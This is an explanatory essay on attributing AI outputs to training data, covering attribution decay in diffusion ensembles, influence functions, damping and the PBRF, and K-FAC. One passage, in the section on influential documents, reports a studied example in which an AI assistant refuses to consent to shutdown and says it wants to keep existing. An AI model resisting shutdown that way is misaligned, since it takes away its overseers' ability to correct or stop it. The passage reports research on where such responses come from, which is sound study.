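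This approach suits the evidence from music, where current scores are mostly too noisy to base payments on. It also pays the owners of interchangeable works, who would get almost nothing if payment followed leave-one-out effects. Zhang and colleagues object to flat fees because some works contribute more than others and because the fees don't grow with the company's revenue. A revenue pool answers the second objection. The first is harder to answer, because if every creator gets the same rate, the most distinctive ones have the most reason to leave. When several leave together, the loss can exceed the sum of the losses from each leaving alone.

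If owners negotiated separate prices instead, each one's bargaining power would depend on the leave-one-out effect. No developer would pay much for one of the hundred pages, because it could do without that page. If a hundred people each owned one page, though, any 81 of them could withhold the fact by refusing together. This assumes the developer needs their permission, which the fair use rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* put in doubt for American authors. Where the law requires a licence, a collecting society such as GEMA can negotiate over the group effect, which is what the developer would lose without the licence, and its members can divide the money by any rule they agree on.

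## Outputs that no single source changes

Retraining can't measure the effect of one picture among millions, because random variation between training runs swamps it. Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists at MIT, avoided that problem for image generators by building models in which they could switch off any one source after training. The more pictures a model had trained on, the less its output changed when they switched off a source, even if that source was everything by one artist or every photograph of one person. They call this *attribution decay*. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) presented the result as bad news for artists who are suing AI companies. The experiments support a claim about single sources, but some of the commentary goes much further and treats the images as derived from nobody's work.

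### Switching off one source

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, a preprint, describe the method. Where a developer would normally train one diffusion network, they train an *ensemble* of 22 or 24, each on about half of the data. To generate a picture, each member estimates the noise in the current noisy image $x_t$, and the program uses the average of the estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} f_j(x_t)$$

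Here $f_j$ is one member and $M$ is the set of members in use. A training picture can affect the output only through the members that trained on it, so leaving those members out of $M$ removes its influence completely.

The difficulty is to remove one source without removing others along with it. Dai and Gifford give every source its own code, with one digit for each member of the ensemble. A 1 means that the member trains on the source. All the codes differ, and all have the same number of 1s. With four members and two 1s in each code, there is room for six sources:

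| Source | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To remove A, the researchers switch off members 1 and 2. B still contributes through member 3, and F through both remaining members. Removing A can't completely remove another source, because that source's 1s would all have to be in the same places as A's, making the two codes identical.

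An ensemble of $n$ members can give distinct codes to $\binom{n}{n/2}$ sources when half the digits in each code are 1. That is 6 sources for four members and 705,432 for 22, so a small ensemble replaces hundreds of thousands of retrained models. A source can be a single picture, or all the pictures by one artist if they share a code.

For each generated picture $y$, the program then starts again from the same random noise with one source switched off, and repeats this for every source in turn. The *counterfactual radius* is the largest change that results:

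$$r(y) = \max_{s}\, D\left(y,\; y_{\setminus s}\right)$$

where $y_{\setminus s}$ is the picture made without source $s$ and $D$ is a measure of the distance between pictures. If the radius is zero, the ensemble would have made the same picture without any one of its sources.

Gifford calls this the first exact method of its kind, and it is exact for the ensemble's own members. However, some of the ensembles in the preprint worked on compressed images encoded with part of Stable Diffusion, which may have been trained on some of the same images. Dai and Gifford therefore built a second version of the face ensembles, with an encoder they trained themselves on separate photographs.

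### How the radius shrinks

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) announced the full results in August 2026, when the journal *Nature Communications* published the study. The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius fell as an inverse power law, which has the form

$$r \approx C\,N^{-k}$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Each time the training set grows tenfold, the radius falls by the same factor. It never reaches zero, so whether a picture counts as unattributable depends on how small a change one is willing to ignore. In the 2024 preprint, the radius was exactly zero for only 14 of 3,731 generated digits, in a test where every pixel had to be either black or white.

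Two features of the design make the decline in the radius more convincing. The radius is the largest change that any single source causes, so chance alone should raise it in a bigger collection, which usually has more sources. Switching off a source also turns off half the ensemble, which probably changes the picture by more than the source itself did.

According to MIT, the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale to check that the decay was not caused by switching members off, and the decay appeared there too. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data each time, and in models that follow text prompts.

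The evidence is thinner at the top of the range. In the preprint, which covered 23 ensembles, Dai and Gifford examined only six generated pictures from each of two ensembles trained on 50,000 images, because every picture needed 50,000 alternatives. The decline was clear in pixel distance but weaker on four other measures of similarity, and on two of those it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. MIT reports that the published study found a significant decline both by pixels and by meaning. The preprint also extrapolates the trend to 100 million images, about 600 times its largest training set, and predicts changes too small to see.

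The results for artists need careful reading because one collection has very few works per artist. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces the study's best-known illustration, which shows a portrait generated after training on work by 744 artists, beside versions made with one artist left out. The preprint describes a collection with that number of artists. It holds 1,336 portraits, fewer than two per artist on average, so leaving out an artist removes only a picture or two. Another collection has 50,000 works by 2,108 artists, or about 24 each, which makes it a better test of what happens when an artist's whole body of work is left out.

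The preprint also found that in small training sets, the source whose removal changed a picture most tended to look like that picture. In large training sets it often didn't, and removing the source that looked most like the picture often made no visible difference. An artist who finds her drawing among the training images closest to an output therefore can't conclude from this that the output depended on it.

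### Different photographs, the same face

Attribution decay is less surprising if two networks trained on different pictures compute nearly the same thing. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this on photographs of celebrities. They removed near-duplicates, split the photographs into two non-overlapping sets, and trained one network on each. Then they started both networks from the same random noise.

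With up to 100 photographs in each set, each network reproduced its own training photographs, so the two outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training photographs. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble anything in either set. In at least one case, though, the two networks started from the same noise and produced different faces.

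This experiment removes far more than one source. Without either one of the two sets of 100,000 photographs, the face would have been almost the same. This similarity probably also explains why removing half the members of the MIT ensembles has so little effect, since members trained on different halves of a large collection will mostly agree.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the result with two other training objectives. They then looked at finer detail by adding different amounts of noise to real photographs and comparing the directions in which the two networks would change them. The directions agreed closely with heavy noise, but at the lightest noise tested their similarity was only 0.55, where 1 means identical. The overall layout of a generated face may not depend on which photographs the network saw, while its finest details still do.

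Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to simple statistics. They consider a network that can only do linear arithmetic. Its output has an exact formula:

$$x = \hat\mu + \hat\Sigma^{1/2}\left(\hat\Sigma + \sigma_T^2 I\right)^{-1/2}\left(x_T - \hat\mu\right)$$

Here $x_T$ is the starting noise, $\sigma_T$ is its strength and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training pictures affect the formula only through their average $\hat\mu$ and through $\hat\Sigma$, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Two random halves of a large collection have almost the same $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$, so the formula gives almost the same picture for both. Real networks trained on two sets of 30,000 faces made pictures that resembled the formula's predictions.

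If a model averages 30,000 photographs with pixel brightness from 0 to 255, removing one photograph shifts the average at any pixel by at most 255/29,999, or less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Nobody could see the change, even though the average is made entirely from those photographs.

Wang and colleagues also divided photographs unevenly, so that the two halves differed in their average or their spread. The outputs of the two networks then matched much less closely. Removing a random half of a network's data has little effect because the other half has the same statistics, but removing a half chosen to differ has a larger effect.

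How long a model trains also partly determines whether its outputs depend on any single source. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, explain why large diffusion models don't merely reproduce their training images, as a perfectly trained one would. The time a model needs to begin memorizing grows in proportion to the number of training images, and developers stop long before then. With the same data and enough extra training, the model would start to produce copies, and each copy would depend on its original unless the collection contained duplicates.

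### Pictures made of patches

Averages explain the broad look of a generated picture but explain less about where its details come from. Small parts of the picture may still be derived from individual training pictures, even if the whole is not. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that certain networks make new pictures by combining small patches from many training pictures.

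A perfectly trained network can only copy its training pictures. Moving the noisy image closer to one of them makes that picture more likely to be the original, so the next steps move the image even closer to it. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, can't copy in this way because they compute each pixel only from a small area around it (locality) and apply the same rule everywhere (translational equivariance).

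Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best a network could do under these restrictions. In their solution, each small area of the image moves towards a patch of some training picture, and distant areas can move towards patches of different pictures. They prove that, once the process settles, each pixel has exactly the color of the central pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings.

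The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. An output is possible if every pixel has the majority color in the 3-by-3 square around it. A picture with one black half and one white half qualifies. So does a fine checkerboard, because each pixel matches four of its eight neighbors, making five of the nine pixels in its square the same color. A single white pixel on a black background does not qualify, because the other eight pixels in its square are black. The rule allows an enormous number of new pictures from just two training pictures.

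The theory predicts the output of small trained networks well. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their equations and to real networks, after setting the patch size for each stage of generation to match the network. Across four collections of small images, the equations typically explained about 90 percent or more of the variation between pixels. They also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which arise because distant parts of the image develop without any check on the total number of legs. The figure fell to 77 percent for a network with *attention*, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect each other and that many current image generators use.

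In this theory, anyone could list the training picture that supplied each pixel. In the black-and-white case, every output would be black without the white picture, so any output containing white depends on that picture. If the collection had a thousand more white pictures, every white pixel would still come from a white training picture, but removing any one of them would change nothing. Real photographs fall between these cases. A patch of blue sky has close matches in thousands of photographs, so if one were removed, the next closest would do just as well, while a patch from an unusual tattoo might have only one match.

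The list would therefore be a record of matches, which is weaker than a record of causes. Zhao and colleagues built patch scores on this theory and found that they only weakly predicted the results of retraining. The patches are also under about five pixels across in the last stages of generation, and few artists would recognize their work in a piece that size. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* quotes the physicist Giulio Biroli, who calls the theory an important part of the story but "not the whole story". The article also notes that language models produce new work without relying on locality or equivariance.

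### Grammar without examples

According to MIT, it is still an open question whether attribution decay holds for large language models. The nearest evidence concerns grammar in small models. English speakers know that "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and that "noticed herself" is not. A model has learned the rule if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

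In 2024, Abhinav Patil and colleagues tested whether a model needs examples of a rule to learn it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they took a set of sentences from English Wikipedia, removed those that directly showed the rule, and trained models on the rest. The models could still learn the rules, generally with modest losses in accuracy. The same year, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald found that models can learn a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from related constructions that are more common. Other researchers have found limits to this kind of learning, which fails for some constructions.

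The filtering showed that models must learn the rules from other sentences, but not which ones. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify them. (William Dai, at Yale, is not the Dai of the MIT study.) They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of the 15 phenomena, they ranked every sentence using influence functions, which estimate a sentence's effect from gradients. They set aside the sentences that directly showed the rule, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest and retrained. For comparison, they also retrained after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The checks used 270 trained models in all.

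Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon and in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. Removing one rule's selected sentences lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points and on the other rules by a median of 0.3.

Many of the selected sentences shared part of the rule's structure. For the rule about "themselves", one was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the right kind of pronoun but lacks the clause that makes the test sentence hard. Sentences that directly showed a rule made up a median of 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences. For five phenomena, the researchers removed 60,000 of the direct examples, which did less harm than removing the indirect ones. That comparison is rough because many direct examples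 stayed in the training data.

Probably no single one of these 60,000 sentences mattered, but together they make up 2.5 percent of the data, and the models' grasp of a rule measurably depended on them. So an ability can depend on an identifiable group of sources even though no member of the group is needed and most of them don't display the ability. However, these groups follow the structure of English and include sentences by many authors, so they wouldn't help a writer who wanted credit.

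The test sentences come from templates with a limited vocabulary, and the losses tended to be largest for rules the models had barely learned. Part of the damage may therefore have been to shallow patterns that happened to fit the templates. Dai and colleagues also expect the influential sentences to look different in larger models.

### From "no one source" to "no source"

MIT quotes Dai making a cautious version of the argument. He says that if removing each piece of data in turn changes nothing, "it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any one of them". That is right if attribution means counterfactual dependence on a single source. But the output may still depend on the training data as a whole, or on some group of sources within it.

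To see why, suppose an engineer removes the sources one after another, retraining each time, until none is left. Call the original picture $y_0$ and the picture after $i$ removals $y_i$. For any ordinary measure of distance,

$$D(y_0, y_N) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} D(y_{i-1}, y_i)$$

The left side is large, because $y_0$ is a portrait and $y_N$ is the meaningless output of an untrained network, so the steps on the right can't all be zero. The radius measures only the first step, for every possible choice of the first source. Even if that step is always small, later steps may be large, or many tiny steps may add up.

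An opinion poll works in much the same way. Leaving out any one of 2,000 respondents barely moves the result, and another 2,000 people chosen at random would have given almost the same figure. The result still comes from the people the pollster interviewed, but none of them could claim it as theirs. An artist whose work helped train a large image generator is in roughly the same position.

#### Removing sources together

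Dai and Gifford say in the preprint that they did not test removing several sources in combination, but a similar check of theirs showed that removing a group large enough to cover a whole subject does matter. They treated all the pictures of one digit, or of one type of clothing, as a single source and removed it. The ensembles then generated that digit or garment much less often. So did networks retrained without it, except in the case of pullovers, which the program that sorted the outputs probably confused with similar clothes.

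When Yavuz asked whether the findings cleared technology companies of responsibility, Dai said that the model would not exist if every artist's work were removed. The artists who refuse permission or sue together might be a smaller group, such as the illustrators one agency represents. The published accounts give no results for groups like these, and the disjoint halves suggest that the effect of removing a group's work would depend on the group. Removing all the artists who work in one style might matter more than removing a random selection.

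#### Ensembles and ordinary networks

Commercial generators are not ensembles with coded training sets, so their developers can't switch off a source in this way. The evidence that ordinary networks behave like these ensembles comes from small-scale retraining. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford trained 385 networks, one on a full set of 384 images and each of the others with a different image left out. For every generated picture, they compared the eight images whose removal mattered most with the eight that looked most similar to it. The two lists overlapped for 283 of 1,024 pictures with the retrained networks and 272 with the ensembles, against 159 expected by chance. This shows that the two kinds of model behave similarly on average, but not that the same images matter in both.

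The checks also use small training sets, where attribution decay is weakest, because retraining takes a lot of compute. For a single large network, the evidence is mainly the trend and the agreement between networks trained on separate data. Both support the same conclusion, and it would be surprising if ordinary networks behaved very differently from ensembles, though a quantity fitted on ensembles may not carry over exactly.

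#### Copies and echoes

Duplicates cause a deeper problem, as they did for the page of Austen. If a collection contains the same photograph under both the photographer's name and a museum's, a perfect copy of it could have a radius of zero and count as unattributable. Kadkhodaie and colleagues could rule out this explanation for their faces because they had removed near-duplicates first, but web collections contain many copies of famous pictures.

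Dai told Yavuz that a model might still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* after all of Hockney's work had been removed from its training data, if traces of the painting remained there. Yavuz gives parodies and other derivative images as examples of such traces. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) makes a similar point about Picasso. But, as with the novel and its parody, the model's image would not exist if Hockney had never painted.

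Gifford has suggested that companies revise their models to guarantee unattributable outputs, as a way to show that they are not making derivatives of anyone's work. This guarantee would be useful if the developer first grouped every copy of a work under one source. Otherwise, an output that copies a work could count as unattributable, because removing any one copy of the work might not change the output.

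A single source may matter more when a prompt names an obscure illustrator. The model may have learned what that name means from only a few dozen captioned pictures. The relevant training set may then be closer to 50 images than to 5 billion, and removing that illustrator's work might change the output a great deal. The published study included models that follow text prompts, but a general test of prompts would not show what happens with rare names.

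#### Does taking more data reduce liability?

If courts decided infringement by removing one work and checking whether the output changed, a developer could protect itself by training on more works without permission. Dai told Yavuz that if training counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". He also said that a company could use the result of such a removal in court to argue against infringement. Yavuz objects that the company could still be liable for the training itself.

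Current US law gives the independent creation defense less room than this suggests, because access to a work helps to prove copying, and training on more works gives a developer access to more of them. Dai and Gifford argue in the preprint that an unattributable picture "needs no *access* to any given piece of training data". Their argument is about what a different model could have done, but a court assessing access considers what this developer actually used. The argument matters more to scholars who would decide independent creation by asking whether a different model could have made the same picture.

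James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor who co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*, told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would show whether a resemblance came from copying or from coincidence. But he said the paper gives reason to think it "will fail for interesting models". Courts and technologists would then need other ways to assess copying. For text, they can already look for a long verbatim match, which is just as convincing however much other data the model trained on. Pictures have no equally sharp test, because two photographs of the same bridge can look alike even if neither photographer copied the other.

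## Influence functions

William Dai and colleagues used *influence functions* to find the sentences from which their models had learned grammar. An influence function uses a trained model to estimate how that model would change if one training example were weighted slightly differently. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in 1974 to study how much a single unusual observation can change a statistic, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

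For simple models, an influence score accurately estimates an example's leave-one-out effect with little compute. For neural networks, it estimates a different quantity, so it is harder to use as evidence that an output derives from a source.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

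To see what one example $z$ contributes, give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and find the new minimum:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ adds a second copy of $z$. Setting it to $-1/N$ cancels the copy already there, which amounts to removing $z$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

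A small change in $\epsilon$ upsets this balance, and the weights have to move to restore it. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how fast they move:

$$H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of the second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same push from $z$ moves the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but barely moves them where it curves sharply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

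The last step goes from the weights to the output. Let $f$ be some measurement of the model's behavior, such as the log probability of a particular answer. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in $f$, and with $\epsilon = -1/N$ the estimated effect of removing $z$ is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

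None of this requires training a second model. An engineer can also compute $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once per query and multiply it by the gradient of each training example.

### An average of four numbers

The smallest possible model has one weight, $\theta$, which it uses to predict every number in a list. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the average of the list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the best $\theta$ is 4.

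The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the average by $\frac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

The gap arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. The exact shift is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the formula omits the denominator, which is 3/4 when $\epsilon = -1/4$.

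Now repeat each number 100 times, so that the list has 400 entries and still averages 4.

| Change to the list | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the only 10 from four numbers | −1.5 | −2 |
| Remove one of the hundred 10s from 400 numbers | −0.0150 | −0.0150 |
| Remove all hundred 10s | −1.5 | −2 |

For a single 10 among 400 numbers, the estimate is almost perfect, but the effect it measures is close to zero. Removing all hundred 10s still shifts the average by −2, as before, and adding up their individual estimates brings back the original error. Large language models are like the longer list, in that the method is most accurate for single documents, but each document has very little effect.

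The query can add its own error. Suppose $f$ is the model's loss on a new number, 3. With the four-number list, that loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by −1.5, to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. Removing the 10 actually moves the average from 4 to 2, which is equally far from 3, so the loss stays at 0.5.

### Two assumptions that networks break

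The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Neural networks usually violate both.

The inverse does not exist when the loss is flat in some direction. In the average example, suppose the model predicts with the sum of two weights, $a + b$, instead of one. Any pair that adds up to 4 fits the list equally well, such as 4 and 0 or 1 and 3. The loss is flat along the line of these pairs, so the curvature is zero and the formula divides by zero. Large networks have enormous numbers of such directions. The extra weight is harmless in this example because all the pairs make the same predictions, but two networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on new inputs.

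Developers also stop training before it converges, to save money or to avoid memorization. At that point the gradient is not zero, and the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. If an engineer removes an example and then trains until the loss stops falling, most of the resulting change may come from the extra training.

### Damping and the question it changes

Researchers patch the formula in two ways. They replace $H$ with the *Gauss–Newton matrix* $G$, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed in proportion to its weights and so never shows downward curvature. They also add a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*:

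$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

In the model with two weights, damping gives a definite answer. Both weights move by the same amount, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ their sum shifts by −1.43, compared with −1.5 before. Damping has little effect in steep directions and keeps the weights nearly still in flat ones.

Damping looks like a numerical convenience, but it changes what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and real retraining into five parts:

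- Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula describes small movements away from the finished ones.
- Damping penalizes any movement away from the finished weights.
- The finished weights are not at a minimum.
- The formula uses a straight line in place of a curve.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

The last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and they were small for most networks. The other three accounted for most of the mismatch. In a small language model, the failure to reach a minimum contributed most.

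Bae and colleagues then wrote down the problem that the damped formula does approximately solve. They call its solution the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF):

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the finished weights, converged or not, and a positive $\epsilon$ now means less weight on $z$. The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on its training data, the second rewards doing worse on $z$, and the third penalizes moving the weights. The PBRF shows how the finished model would change if it were pushed to forget $z$ while everything else stayed as close as possible to how it was, whereas retraining shows what the model would be like if it had never seen $z$.

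To test the difference, they trained five networks on a tenth of a standard collection of handwritten digits and removed one random image at a time. For each removal they compared the influence estimate with the change in test loss under three procedures. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
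| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 removals, so the correlations with retraining are rough, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance. Part of the mismatch with retraining probably comes from random variation between runs, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues described. The estimates did match retraining for logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions.

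Later work has adopted this reinterpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further and describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. The formula does give the exact rate of change as an example's weight in training begins to change, but removing the example entirely is a larger change, whose effect the formula only approximates. Bae and colleagues found that the error of this approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples, so adding up the scores for an author's whole output may be unreliable.

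Whether the changed question matters depends on what the person asking needs to know. Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF still works for finding mislabeled examples. They also consider influence functions arguably more useful than retraining when a model has not converged, because retraining mixes the effect of the example with the effect of more training.

An author who says that a model would have answered differently without her novel is making a claim about how training would have gone without it. The novel may have shaped what the model learned from thousands of later documents. Similarly, some of the email addresses tracked by Borkar and colleagues appeared in the model's output only after it trained on similar names. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) only adjusts the model that the original training produced, so it doesn't account for how the novel's absence would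 have changed later learning.

### Approximating the curvature

Even with damping, the curvature matrix of a large model is too big to store. It has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Koh and Liang's iterative method avoided storing the matrix, but it can take thousands of steps per query, and each step takes about as much computation as a gradient.

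Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a shortcut called *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC). It makes two simplifications. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. It then uses the fact that the gradient for a layer is a product of two lists: the numbers coming into the layer, and the sensitivity of the loss to the numbers going out. If these two lists vary independently of each other, the layer's matrix splits into two much smaller ones:

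$$G_\ell \approx A_\ell \otimes S_\ell$$

$A_\ell$ describes how the inputs vary together, and $S_\ell$ does the same for the output sensitivities. The *Kronecker product*, written $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while $A_\ell$ and $S_\ell$ have 17 million between them. Inverting the large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones.

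Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a corrected version of K-FAC that keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one again from data.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC's estimates against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the iterative method did, and it ran orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both agreed with it more closely than a plain comparison of gradients, which ignores curvature. They did not test how well the PBRF itself captures what happens in training, and they expected it to miss large reorganizations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits.

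### Sampling instead of inverting

Another approach does without the inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, replace the single set of finished weights with many slightly different sets scattered around it, favoring those with low loss. If $\beta_z$ is the weight on example $z$, a standard result gives the effect of changing it:

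$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{d\beta_z} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(f(\theta),\, L(z, \theta)\big)$$

The right side measures whether $f$ and the loss on $z$ rise and fall together across the sampled weights. If the model's probability of an answer tends to drop when its loss on a page rises, the page supports the answer. Directions in which the loss is flat cause no division by zero.

The method gives the same answer as before on the list 1, 2, 3, 10. If the average varies around 4 with variance 1/4, the spread that the four numbers imply, its covariance with the loss on the 10 is −1.5. This is the estimated shift in the average from removing the 10.

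For a real network, someone has to choose how widely to scatter the weights, and that choice affects the scores much as $\lambda$ does. The 2025 preprint reports results that match the best classical influence functions and describes the method as most efficient for narrow questions, where the up-front computation for K-FAC is hard to justify. The presentation lists the choice of settings as an open problem and reports that the method has so far been scaled to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

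### What influential documents look like

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For a given response, they searched at least 10 million sequences of pretraining text and read the ones with the highest influence scores.

In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences merely shared short strings with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential sequences included a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew must leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

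A word problem about a girl selling hair clips produced a similar contrast. One high-scoring sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that held up an elevator, while one for the largest model was a step-by-step explanation of a puzzle about averages.

Language mattered less in larger models too. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports a test in which researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences that had scored highest for the original also influenced the translations, and this effect grew considerably with model size.

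The scores also suggested that responses draw on many sources. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and among eight responses that the researchers plotted for the largest model, none had a sequence that reached 1. Still, in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the response.

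One weakness of the models was that a training sequence had a substantial score only if the part resembling the prompt came before the part resembling the answer. For a question about the first president, a text that mentions the first president and then names George Washington would count, but one that names Washington first would score close to zero.

Nobody retrained the models, so these findings describe only what the scores identify. They also concern only pretraining, although the shutdown response came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The researchers excluded sequences whose score came from just a few tokens, without knowing whether those scores were errors or real effects.

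#### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models answer factual questions and simple math problems. They gave 40 of each to each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, then ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer.

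The math problems solved by the same method tended to share influential documents. For example, a document that scored highly for one question about the slope of a line tended to score highly for slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions did not share influential documents in this way. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

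Documents containing the answer ranked highly more often for factual questions than for math problems. For factual questions, such a document was among the 500 most influential for 55 percent of questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger, which was asked harder questions. For the math problems, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though the 5 million documents contained many of the intermediate steps.

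If this is right, the answer to a slope problem derives from a body of explanations, each contributing a little to many answers. Ruis and colleagues note that the documents that really mattered for math might instead be rare and missing from their sample of 5 million. They consider this unlikely, because the top documents were plainly relevant and the overlap did not appear for control questions that looked like math but required no reasoning.

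The factual results are harder to interpret. For 70 percent of the factual questions put to the larger model, no document in the top 500 contained the answer. The model may have learned the fact from documents outside the sample, or from several that each held part of it, or the scores may have ranked the right documents too low. Ruis and colleagues checked that removing high-scoring examples hurt a model's accuracy, but they used fine-tuning data. For pretraining, they had no list of correct sources to compare the scores with.

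### Checking the scores against known sources

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues made such a list by controlling the models' training data. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without that property. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those items, the removed sentences are the best candidates for the source of the right answer, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

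They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and a separate model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

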